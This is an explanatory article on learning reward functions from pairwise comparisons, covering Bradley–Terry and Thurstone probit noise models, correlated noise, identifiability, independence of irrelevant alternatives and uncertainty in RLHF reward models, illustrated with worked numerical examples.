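# Uncertainty over Reward Functions and Identifiability under Correlated Preference Noise

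## Comparisons, latent utilities and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward function gives each option a number for how good it is. The options might be a chatbot's answers, a robot's routes or the outcomes of a plan. Nobody can write down such a function for most things people care about, so researchers estimate one from comparisons. They show a judge two options, record which one the judge prefers, and look for numbers that would make the recorded choices likely. Psychologists have used this method since the 1920s, and language model developers now use it at scale.

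The estimate is always uncertain, for two kinds of reason. The data are limited, and judges contradict one another and themselves. Some features of a reward function also have no effect on the choices, so even unlimited data would not reveal them. When each answer is a single choice between two options, one such feature is the correlation between the noise in judgements of one option and the noise in judgements of another.

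### From a comparison to a trained policy

The best-known use of learned rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then adjust the language model (the "policy") towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, written for a child, and prefers response A, an everyday comparison, to response B, a textbook paragraph. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, wrongly gives A a lower score (0.4) than B (0.9). Under the Bradley–Terry formula explained below, those scores imply a 38% chance that a judge prefers A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability,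 here 0.97, and the training step lowers it by raising A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of such corrections, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it is used for what no program can check, such as style and subtle preferences. Even there, it is doubtful that a single number can represent a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent any preferences that obey a few axioms. In *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the book, Lambert objects that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and sometimes form cycles. The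 standard models assume a single utility function anyway and treat deviations from it as noise.

### Latent utility and two formulas for a pair

Latent utility is the unobserved value an option has for a judge at the moment of judging. It is the sum of a mean, which is the option's reward, and random noise. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as who the judge is, what mood they are in and whether they read to the end. A random utility model, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) defines it, adds the rule that a judge who sees a set of options picks the one with the highest latent utility. The judge's choice therefore always matches their utilities at that moment, and any inconsistency between choices comes from the noise.

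To get a probability out of this, someone has to choose a distribution for the noise. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with one great convenience: the difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve. Writing r(A) for the reward of A, the result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With rewards of 3 and 1 the difference is 2, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 0.88.

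The probit model uses normal noise instead. If A and B have means μ(A) and μ(B), standard deviations s(A) and s(B), and independent noise, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set the two formulas side by side, and the contrast is plain. Bradley–Terry has one unknown per option, while the probit version can also let some options provoke more varied reactions than others. Take means of 3 and 1 again, with both standard deviations equal to 1. The denominator is √2, the ratio is 1.41, and the probability is 0.92. A blog post on econometrics, *A simple model of choice* (2019), works through the same numbers and gets 0.92 a second time by drawing 10,000 pairs of utilities and counting.

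The gap between 0.88 and 0.92 comes from the models' different noise distributions, not from a disagreement about the judges. The difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.81, against 1.41 for the two normal draws, so noise is more likely to reverse the same reward gap of 2 under Bradley–Terry. Conversely, a reward gap can't be inferred from a win rate without knowing the noise, since an observed win rate of 92% implies a gap of 2.4 under Bradley–Terry and 2.0 under this probit model.

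### Variance, covariance and correlation

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing the covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

An example with two judges and two options shows why this matters. The first judge values A at 4 and B at 3, and the second values A at 2 and B at 1, so both prefer A. The mean is 3 for A and 2 for B, and each variance is 1. The judge who is above average on A is also above average on B, so the covariance and correlation are both 1. If the judges' values for B are exchanged, the first judge values A at 4 and B at 1, and the second values A at 2 and B at 3. The means and variances stay the same, but the covariance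 and correlation fall to −1, and the second judge now prefers B.

With covariance included, the square root in the probit formula becomes √(s(A)² + s(B)² − 2 cov(A, B)). L. L. Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the model, included a term for this correlation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In the example with means 3 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability from 0.92 to 0.98, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.88. Correlation therefore affects what judges choose, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that it cannot be recovered from single pairwise choices.

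### What "identifiable" means

A much simpler case shows how data can fail to determine a feature of a model. Adding 5 to every reward changes rewards of 3 and 1 to 8 and 6, but their difference is still 2 and the Bradley–Terry probability is still 0.88. The same holds for every other pair because, as Lambert also points out, only differences in scores enter the formula. The original and shifted rewards therefore predict every vote equally well, and no number of votes can distinguish them.

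A feature of a model is identifiable if the probabilities of the observable answers determine it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference r(A) − r(B) is identifiable but the level of r(A) is not. The usual remedy is a normalisation, a convention that picks one model from a set that no data can distinguish. For instance, *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) requires the utilities to sum to zero, which turns utilities of 3 and 1 into 1 and −1. This makes the numbers unique but adds no information about the options. An option with reward −1 is not necessarily bad in any absolute sense, so a product team would be mistaken to discard responses just because their scores are negative.

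The added amount can also be random, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note, provided all the options share it. A judge who values everything 5 points higher when in a generous mood still makes the same choices as when in a sour one. Comparisons therefore don't depend on how generous the judge is, which is one reason people prefer them to ratings. It is also a reason comparisons cannot show whether any of the options was good enough.

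### Four judges and a million judges

Suppose four judges compare A with B and split two against two, while a million judges compare C with D and also split evenly. The two pairs call for different responses, but any method that reports only a best guess treats them alike, with a win rate of 50% and a reward gap of zero. Priors and posteriors let us state the difference between the pairs exactly.

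A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution after. A point estimate is a single value that summarizes the distribution, such as its mean. Suppose the unknown is the share of all judges who would prefer A to B, and the prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the two–two split, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.15 to 0.85. In Bradley–Terry terms, this corresponds to a reward gap between −1.8 and 1.8, so A may be much better than B or much worse. After the million votes, the same interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501. Both posteriors have a mean of 0.5, so a table of point estimates would show no difference.

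The four votes leave estimation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the reward function that comes from limited data. More votes reduce it. Utility variance is the spread of an option's latent utility across people or occasions. It persists even after a million votes, and further votes of the same kind only measure its effects more precisely. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) makes this distinction for its own method, which learns a distribution of utilities for each option. The distribution represents "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the judges but is not available to the model, and it need not narrow to a point even with infinite data.

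Much of the literature calls estimation uncertainty "epistemic" and randomness in the data "aleatoric". *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for quantifying uncertainty in reward models, gives a standard way to separate them. If a vote is coded as 1 or 0, the variance of the next vote is the variance of the win rate under the posterior plus the average variance that would remain if the win rate were known. For both pairs the total is 0.25, as for a fair coin. The epistemic part is 0.036 with four judges and 0.00000025 with a million. The total variance alone therefore doesn't distinguish ignorance from a well-measured division of opinion. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among trained models separately from disagreement among human annotators.

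Even the million votes can't show why the judges are evenly split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe worlds that all produce the same even split. The judges may share the same preferences and answer this question at random. Half may always prefer C and the other half always D. Or none may have a preference, but the form forced them to choose. If the judges share the same preferences, it makes sense to average over the noise. If they are divided, different people may need different answers. If the votes hide ties, that is a reason to ask again or abstain. They proved that no test on anonymous forced choices can tell such worlds apart more reliably than a coin toss.

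Utility variance can also mislead when the vote is lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, for illustration, 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units. Yet four votes in five go against the mention, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair gives the mention a reward 1.4 below the alternative. More data would reduce the uncertainty in that figure. The model estimates the vote correctly, but its reward should not be read as average benefit.

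Estimation uncertainty persists even in large reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models trained independently on the same data. For the responses that judges had preferred, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a reward gap of 2 raises the predicted probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 88%. Some of this spread may be harmless, since a model whose scores are all 5 points higher adds to the variance but predicts the same votes. *RewardUQ* recommends a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero to remove this artefact.

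The same artefact appears in Bayesian inference. If r(A) and r(B) have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum and difference are also independent. Votes between A and B carry information only about the difference, so its posterior narrows as votes accumulate, while the posterior for the sum keeps its prior variance of 2 however many votes are collected. In a direction that the data cannot identify, the posterior equals the prior, so a tight interval there reflects only the modeller's assumptions.

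Anyone who fits or evaluates a reward model therefore needs to know which statements about a reward function a given set of comparisons supports. Enough votes from the right judges can establish that "most judges prefer A to B". No number of votes can establish that "A has a reward of 3". It is harder to tell whether the comparisons support "A is better on average" or "people who like A will also like C", because that depends on the noise model and on the kind of answer the judges gave.

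## Choosing a noise model

The simplest common noise models for comparisons give every option the same noise variance and treat the noise in different options as independent. The most general one gives each option its own variance and each pair of options its own correlation. This model is harder to fit, and for many purposes the extra generality has no benefit.

### Four models in order of generality

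Most reward models use logistic noise, which is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes little compute and extends easily to choices among more than two options, where the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' rewards. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews its many extensions, including the reward models of RLHF.

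Thurstone's Case V replaces the logistic noise with uncorrelated normal noise that has the same variance for every option. The change makes little practical difference. If A beats B in 76% of votes and B beats C in 76%, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C in 91% and Case V predicts 92%. Few datasets could distinguish the two models, so one can choose whichever is more convenient. Case V is still in use. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits it to a language model's choices among 500 concepts, with every standard deviation fixed at 1.

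Case III keeps the correlations at zero but gives each option its own variance, which suits comparisons where judges disagree more about some options than others. An option whose mean utility is higher by 1 wins 76% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 62% when one of them is 3. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses this model for language models' preferences over outcomes and treats the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent those preferences are. Since the model assumes zero correlations, a poor fit could also mean that the utilities of the outcomes are correlated.

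The correlated probit model leaves the covariance matrix unrestricted. To see where the covariance term in the probit formula comes from, write d(i) for the amount by which the utility of option i deviates from its mean. The difference between two utilities then deviates from its own mean by d(i) − d(j). The square of that is d(i)² + d(j)² − 2d(i)d(j), and averaging each term gives

Var(U(i) − U(j)) = Var(i) + Var(j) − 2 Cov(i, j).

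Suppose a judge's scores for two options are normally distributed, with means 1 apart and unit variances. With no correlation, the difference between the scores has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414, so the judge prefers the better option with probability Φ(1/1.414) = 0.760. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.632, so the probability rises to Φ(1/0.632) = 0.943. This is because a judge who overrates one option tends to overrate the other by a similar amount, and most of the noise cancels in the difference. A negative correlation raises the variance of the difference above 2, which makes the judge less likely to prefer the better option than with no correlation.

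### Thurstone's law and its missing term

Thurstone used the same relation in the opposite direction, to get from a win rate to a gap between means. *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the complete law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the means, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and r the correlation. x₁₂ is the observed win rate converted to standard deviations, so a win rate of 0.943 becomes 1.58. With that win rate, unit variances and r = 0.8, the gap S₁ − S₂ is 1. Setting r to zero with the same data gives a gap of 2.24.

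*A Law of Comparative Judgment* lists five cases of the law. Case I applies the full equation to one judge who repeats each comparison many times, and Case II applies it to a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III sets the correlation r to zero. Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations are nearly equal, which makes the equation linear, and Case V assumes they are exactly equal.

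Thurstone dropped r partly for practical reasons. Each pair of options supplies one equation, so if each pair has its own r, the unknowns always outnumber the equations. If all pairs share one r, there are 2n − 1 unknowns for n options. Five options then give ten equations for nine unknowns, but Thurstone still thought the arithmetic "almost prohibitive" for a long list of options.

The other reason was psychological. A generous mood raises a judge's opinion of both handwriting specimens, which makes r positive, while contrast makes r negative because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected the contrast effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting, and called r = 0 a safe assumption there. His guess about handwriting is a weak basis for assuming that chatbot responses are uncorrelated.

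Thurstone was warier of the equal-variance assumption, which he wrote "should not be made without experimental test". *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* nevertheless used Case V for a group of judges. His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, offered a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

Mosteller (1951) gave a better defence of Case V in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showing that the method also works if all pairs have the same correlation. Every difference then has the same variance, so the correlation rescales all the gaps without changing their relative sizes. Correlation distorts the relative sizes when some pairs are much more correlated than others. In a companion paper of the same title, Mosteller (1951) found that if one option has an unusual standard deviation, the method misplaces that option but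 still spaces the others correctly.

For decades, correlated noise models were hard to compute. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model*, report that most applications kept to Cases III and V because maximum likelihood for correlated utilities requires integrals over many dimensions. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, had already shown how to fit such models in seconds with standard software. Even with this software, single pairwise choices are not informative about correlation.

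### Red buses, blue buses and near-duplicate responses

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. The logistic model has this property because the ratio for A and B is exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)), which does not include any other option's reward. According to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, it is the only random utility model with this property.

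The standard counterexample to IIA goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. In Bierlaire's version, in *Nested logit*, commuters choose between a car and a red bus. The two take equally long, and only travel time matters, so half the commuters take each. The operator then paints half the buses blue. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must keep their one-to-one ratio, and the blue bus is as good as the red, so each gets a third. Repainting has raised the buses' total share from 1/2 to 2/3. A sensible model would leave the car with 1/2 and give each bus colour 1/4.

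The correlated probit model can do this. Give all three options equal means and unit variances, and let ρ be the correlation between the two buses. The car wins if it beats the red bus and also beats the blue one. The two differences both contain the car's utility, so their correlation is (1 + ρ)/2, and a standard result for normal variables gives

P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

This equals 1/3 when ρ = 0, 0.43 when ρ = 0.8 and 1/2 when ρ = 1. Case V assumes ρ = 0, so it makes the same mistake as the logistic model here, even though it doesn't satisfy IIA exactly. Switching from logistic to normal noise fixes this only if the model also includes the correlation.

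Chatbot responses raise the same problem, since a language model can easily produce two answers that differ by a few words. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider a population in which 60% of judges like one kind of response and 40% like another. When the judges choose among two near-duplicates of the popular kind and one response of the other kind, the majority splits its votes, and the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logistic model fitted to these choices gives the less popular response a reward 0.29 higher than either of the other two. If the same judges vote on pairs instead, the fitted reward is 0.41 higher for the popular kind.

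The size of the majority needed to avoid this depends on the number of options and on how often each kind of response appears. With pairs, any majority is enough. According to a formula from Xu and colleagues, if judges choose from sets of four and 80% of the responses are of one kind, more than 66% of judges must prefer that kind for it to earn the higher reward. In sets larger than two, the more often the system produces the kind of response people prefer, the larger the majority that kind needs.

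They also trained real reward models on answers to one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, and picked its own answers about 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs of answers, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. After training on 800 sets of four answers, three of them from GPT-4, it did worse than chance. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated judges, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism causes problems in practice.

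### Where correlation comes from

Two options' utilities are correlated when the options share features about which judges' tastes differ. Let w be a judge's taste for detail, with mean 0 and variance 1 across judges. A long response gains w, a short response loses w, and every response also receives independent noise with variance 0.25. Each utility then has variance 1.25. Two long responses have covariance 1 and correlation 0.8, while a long and a short response have correlation −0.8. With several features, the covariance between responses i and j is x(i)ᵀ Ω x(j), where x(i) lists the features of response i and Ω is the covariance matrix of the tastes. If every judge had the same taste for detail, this source of correlation would vanish, however similar the responses were.

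If half the judges have w = 1 and the other half have w = −1, the variances and correlations are the same as if w were standard normal. But no judge is in the middle, where a normal distribution puts most of them. Thurstone thought it safe to assume normality only if a group is "not split in some curious way with prejudices". A correlated probit model fitted to a divided group can match its covariance matrix and still misdescribe the individual judges.

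Film ratings show both positive and negative correlations. In the model that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted to Netflix data, the correlation is 0.57 between the two volumes of *Kill Bill* and −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández point out that such correlations are useful in practice because they suggest which options can substitute for one another.

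### Nested logit, mixed logit and mixtures

A full covariance matrix is one of several ways to relax IIA, and it needs the most parameters when there are many options. With n options, the model has n means and n(n+1)/2 variances and covariances, or n(n+3)/2 parameters before normalisation.

| Model | Parameters before normalisation | Example with 10 options | Correlation between options |
|---|---|---|---|
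| Bradley–Terry, Case V | n | 10 | None |
| Case III | 2n | 20 | None |
| Nested logit with k nests | n + k | 12 (two nests) | Positive, within nests |
| Mixture of k groups of judges | kn + k − 1 | 21 (two groups) | From differences between groups |
| Mixed logit with d normally distributed tastes | d(d+3)/2 | 9 (three tastes) | From shared features |
| Correlated probit | n(n+3)/2 | 65 | Any |

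For the 500 concepts in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a correlated probit model would have 125,750 parameters, ten times the 12,500 comparisons collected.

Nested logit sorts similar options into groups, called nests. The judge in effect chooses between car and bus, and then between red and blue, with IIA holding at each step. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, gives each nest a parameter τ, and the correlation within the nest is 1 − τ². In the bus example, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^τ), which is 0.42 at a correlation of 0.8, almost the same as under the probit model. One extra parameter is enough to capture the correlation here, if the right nests are known. They plausibly are for buses, but a chatbot response may resemble one alternative in content and another in tone, and a simple nested model has to put it in a single nest.

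Mixed logit lets tastes vary by giving each judge a logistic model with its own weights on the options' features. The population's choice probabilities are averages over those weights and usually have to be computed numerically. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that as the logistic noise shrinks, the model approaches one in which only the random tastes determine choices, so it can approximate a correlated probit model. Train (2009), in *Probit*, says the probit model's only limitation is its reliance on normal distributions. In his example, a normal distribution of price sensitivity implies that some people prefer to pay more. A mixed logit can avoid this by using a one-sided distribution for price sensitivity.

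A mixture of rankings assigns each judge to one of several groups, each with its own rewards. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) writes such mixtures as random utility models by drawing a judge's group and then adding independent noise to that group's rewards. If the noise is logistic, IIA holds within each group but fails for the population. Researchers have fitted such mixtures to language model preferences, where distinct groups of judges seem at least as plausible as normally distributed tastes.

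The choice between these models should depend on what is already known. Nested logit suits options that fall into obvious categories, mixed logit suits options with measured features, and a mixture model suits people who fall into distinct camps. The unrestricted probit is most attractive for a small, fixed list of options whose similarities nobody can specify in advance.

### When the simple model is enough

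A simple model is enough to predict single votes between two options when nothing links the vote to the judge's other answers. Correlation affects such a vote only by changing the spread of the difference between the two options' noise, so a model that predicts the pair's win rate correctly doesn't need a separate correlation term. Predicting a choice from a larger set, or one person's next answer, does require modeling the correlation.

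A menu, like the buses, illustrates the larger set. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used data on sushi preferences to pick the two items that would best serve a population. With the logistic model, they picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. With the correlated probit, they picked tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item whose utility correlates negatively with that of tuna. The second menu included a favourite for more people in the test data.

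Modeling correlated noise can improve predictions of a judge's next answer. For example, suppose the utilities of two similar responses have correlation 0.8 and the utility of a third is independent of both, all with equal means and unit variances. If a judge has just preferred the first response to the third, and the judge's utilities persist, the chance of also preferring the second to the third is 0.86. Under a Bradley–Terry model with fresh noise for every answer, it is 0.50. The gain is much smaller on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict a choice between two others. The correlated probit and the logistic model were both right 61% of the time for jokes, and on one sushi dataset the probit was right 68% of the time and the logistic model 66%. Differences in average popularity explained most of what could be predicted.

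Even for single votes, the simple model has to predict win rates correctly, and near-duplicates are a good test of this. Suppose an edit improves a response by 0.3, and the old and new versions have unit variances and a correlation of 0.99. The new version beats the old one 98% of the time, but it beats an unrelated response as good as the old version only 58% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the votes against the unrelated response will also predict that the new version beats the old one 58% of the time.

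Near-duplicates can also change the ranking of other options. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that the standard fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is sensitive to them even when all the data are pairwise. That fit ranks options by their average win rate, which depends on the opponents. For example, if A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 80% and A beats C in 55%, then B ranks first, with an average of 60% against 57.5% for A. Adding a copy of A to the data lowers B's average to 53% and A's to 55%, so A ranks first although the judges' preferences haven't changed. The paper's remedy keeps the simple noise model but gives less weight to options that resemble others.

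## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot determine

Even with enough votes to know the exact win rate for every pair of options, what we can learn about the rewards depends on the noise model. If every option has independent noise of the same size, the win rates determine the rewards up to a constant. If the noise can have any covariance matrix, the win rates still determine the order of the mean rewards, but not the distances between them or the noise correlations.

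### Independent noise of a fixed size

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate p implies a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)), so a win rate of 73% implies a gap of 1. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A's reward is 2 above C's, even if nobody has compared A with C. Thurstone's Case V works the same way, with a different formula for the gap.

Reward gaps add up along any chain of comparisons. The comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line between any two options that judges have compared. If each pair of options is joined by a chain of lines, the graph is connected, and the win rates determine all the rewards once we choose the reward of one option.

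If the comparison graph is in two disconnected pieces, each piece has its own free additive constant. Suppose judges compare A only with B and C only with D, and that A and C each win 73% of their votes. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these results, and so do 1, 0, 101 and 100. The votes therefore don't determine whether D is better or worse than A. RLHF data usually have this structure, because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. A model with a separate reward for every response would have at least one free constant per prompt.

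### Rewards computed from features

Reward models avoid this problem by computing rewards from features that many responses share. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) studies the linear case, where the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, and shows that the comparison graph then does not always need to be connected.

Their example has four options and two yes-or-no features, say, whether an answer cites sources and whether it gives an example. In judges' comparisons, an answer that does both beats one that does neither 82% of the time, a gap of 1.5. An answer that only cites sources beats one that only gives an example 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5. The two weights therefore add up to 1.5 and differ by 0.5, so sources are worth 1 and an example is worth 0.5. These weights determine the gap between any two of the four answers, so the answer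 with both features should beat the one with only sources 62% of the time, even though no chain of comparisons links them.

A vote carries information about the weights only through the difference between the two options' features. The weights are identifiable exactly when these differences, across all compared pairs, span the space of possible weights, so that any change to the weights changes at least one compared gap. Li and Xu prove an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which also allows for known constraints, such as weights that sum to one. In the example, the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span the plane. If judges had made only the first comparison, we could learn from the votes that the weights add up to 1.5, but not the value of each weight.

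This result assumes that the reward is linear. If sources and examples together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, the model needs a third weight for the combination, and two win rates cannot determine three weights. The last layer of a neural reward model is also linear, but the condition applies to it only once its input features are frozen, because training otherwise changes them too.

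A feature of the prompt alone, such as whether the question is about medicine, is the same for both responses, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. No number of votes can determine its weight. A response that scores 2 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

Even when the weights are identifiable, a small sample may not give a finite estimate of them. If one answer wins all ten of its votes, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Statisticians call this separation. Li and Xu work out how many responses a given set of comparisons needs to make separation unlikely.

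### Rewards that add up over many steps

A free constant in the reward doesn't change which of a chatbot's answers to one prompt is best, but it can change the best behaviour in a task with many steps.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers judges who compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each segment to get its partial return, then puts the two partial returns into the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences over all pairs of segments of a given length would lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They don't require the preferences to determine the exact reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

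The partial-return model fails this test in tasks that can end at different times. In a grid where an agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is the shortest route. If we add 2 to every reward, each step earns +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. But when judges compare three-step segments, the change adds 6 to both sums, so the predicted preferences stay the same. These preferences can't determine whether the agent should reach the goal or avoid it. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length, which keeps an added constant from changing the best policy.

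Their alternative model uses regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the best total reward the agent can still obtain from a given position. Suppose that each step costs 1 and that one agent takes two steps towards the goal while another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first agent has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of judges prefer the first segment.

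Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. With unlimited preferences over all pairs of segments, the highest-ranked segments are therefore the optimal ones, and the actions in them are the optimal actions in each state. Adding a constant to the reward changes the predicted preferences whenever it changes the optimal actions, as identifiability requires.

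The theorem helps only if people judge by regret. That requires them to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted paid workers' preferences better than partial return did in a delivery game on a grid. The two models agree if both segments start in the same position, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task. A comparison of two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions, so the problem mainly concerns agents and robots that people judge on fragments of their behaviour.

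### Options with different variances

The next step is to let each option have its own variance, as in Thurstone's Case III. Fang and colleagues study a reward model of this kind, which predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response. They prove that two changes to the model leave every win rate the same. The first is to add a constant to all the means, which cancels in the difference just as it does under Bradley–Terry. The second is to multiply all the means and standard deviations by a positive number c:

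c(r(A) − r(B)) / √(c²s(A)² + c²s(B)²) = (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²).

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards. Means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a win rate of 92%, and so do means of 30 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. A response with a standard deviation of 10 under one reward model therefore isn't necessarily more divisive than a response with a standard deviation of 1 under another. In Bradley–Terry, multiplying the rewards and the noise scale by the same positive number also leaves the win rates unchanged. Li and Xu follow the usual practice of fixing the noise scale in advance. The rewards are then in units of noise, and a gap of 1 means a 73% win rate whether the choice is between fonts or medical treatments.

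Other changes can also leave the win rates the same. Three options have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the level and the scale leaves four unknowns, and there are only three win rates. Five options have eight unknowns and ten win rates, but the win rates still don't determine the standard deviations if the means are equal, because each pair then splits evenly whatever the standard deviations are. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the variances to find divisive responses. Fang and colleagues solve it with anchor labels, each of which places a single response relative to fixed thresholds.

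### Correlated noise

Correlations add many more unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues consider correlated probit models of three or more options in which every difference between utilities is noisy. They prove that for any such model, infinitely many others predict the same win rate for every pair. All of these models satisfy the same normalisation: the means sum to zero, each row of the covariance matrix sums to zero, and the variances sum to n. They therefore differ by more than a shift or rescaling.

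A count of the unknowns makes the result plausible. With ten options, the model has 65 parameters. The normalisation removes 12 of them: one through the sum of the means, ten through the rows of the matrix and one through the overall scale. That leaves 53 unknowns, but ten options form only 45 pairs. In general, n options give n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and there are n − 2 more unknowns than win rates. The count implies that some models share all their win rates with others. The theorem is stronger, since it establishes this for every model.

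The shortfall of eight understates the problem when the options are equally good. If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the covariance matrix is. The votes then show that the nine gaps between means are zero, but give no information about the other 44 unknowns, which are variances and covariances.

Three options are enough for an example. Option 1 has mean 1, options 2 and 3 have mean 0, and all variances are 1. Option 1 is uncorrelated with the others. Options 2 and 3 are uncorrelated with each other in one model and have a correlation of 0.8 in the other.

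| Outcome | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 beats option 2 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Option 1 beats option 3 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Option 2 beats option 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Option 1 wins among all three | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| Options 2 and 3 win among all three | 18.3% each | 14.8% each |

The first two rows don't depend on the correlation because neither comparison involves both option 2 and option 3. The third does, and the correlation makes the difference between their utilities less variable, but that difference still has mean zero and so is positive half the time. When all three options are available, option 1 is chosen only if its utility is higher than both of the others. This is more likely when options 2 and 3 are highly correlated, because there is then little more than one chance of an unusually high rival utility, rather than two separate chances. No number of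 pairwise votes can distinguish the two models, but a few hundred three-way choices probably could.

The proof of the theorem generalises this example. If two options have the same mean, a small change to their covariance does not change any win rate. If all the means are different, one can move a mean slightly and adjust the spread of each affected difference so that the ratio of the gap between means to the spread stays the same for every pair.

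Fitting a correlated model to pairwise votes still produces a covariance matrix. In simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, such fits produced correlations between utilities that were independent, and the results could depend on the starting values. When the true means differed and the noise was independent with equal variances, the correlated model fitted to pairs predicted a person's next choice correctly 66% of the time, against 70% for the logistic model. On real data about jokes, films and sushi, it did worse than the logistic model in all 16 variants, by one to five percentage points.

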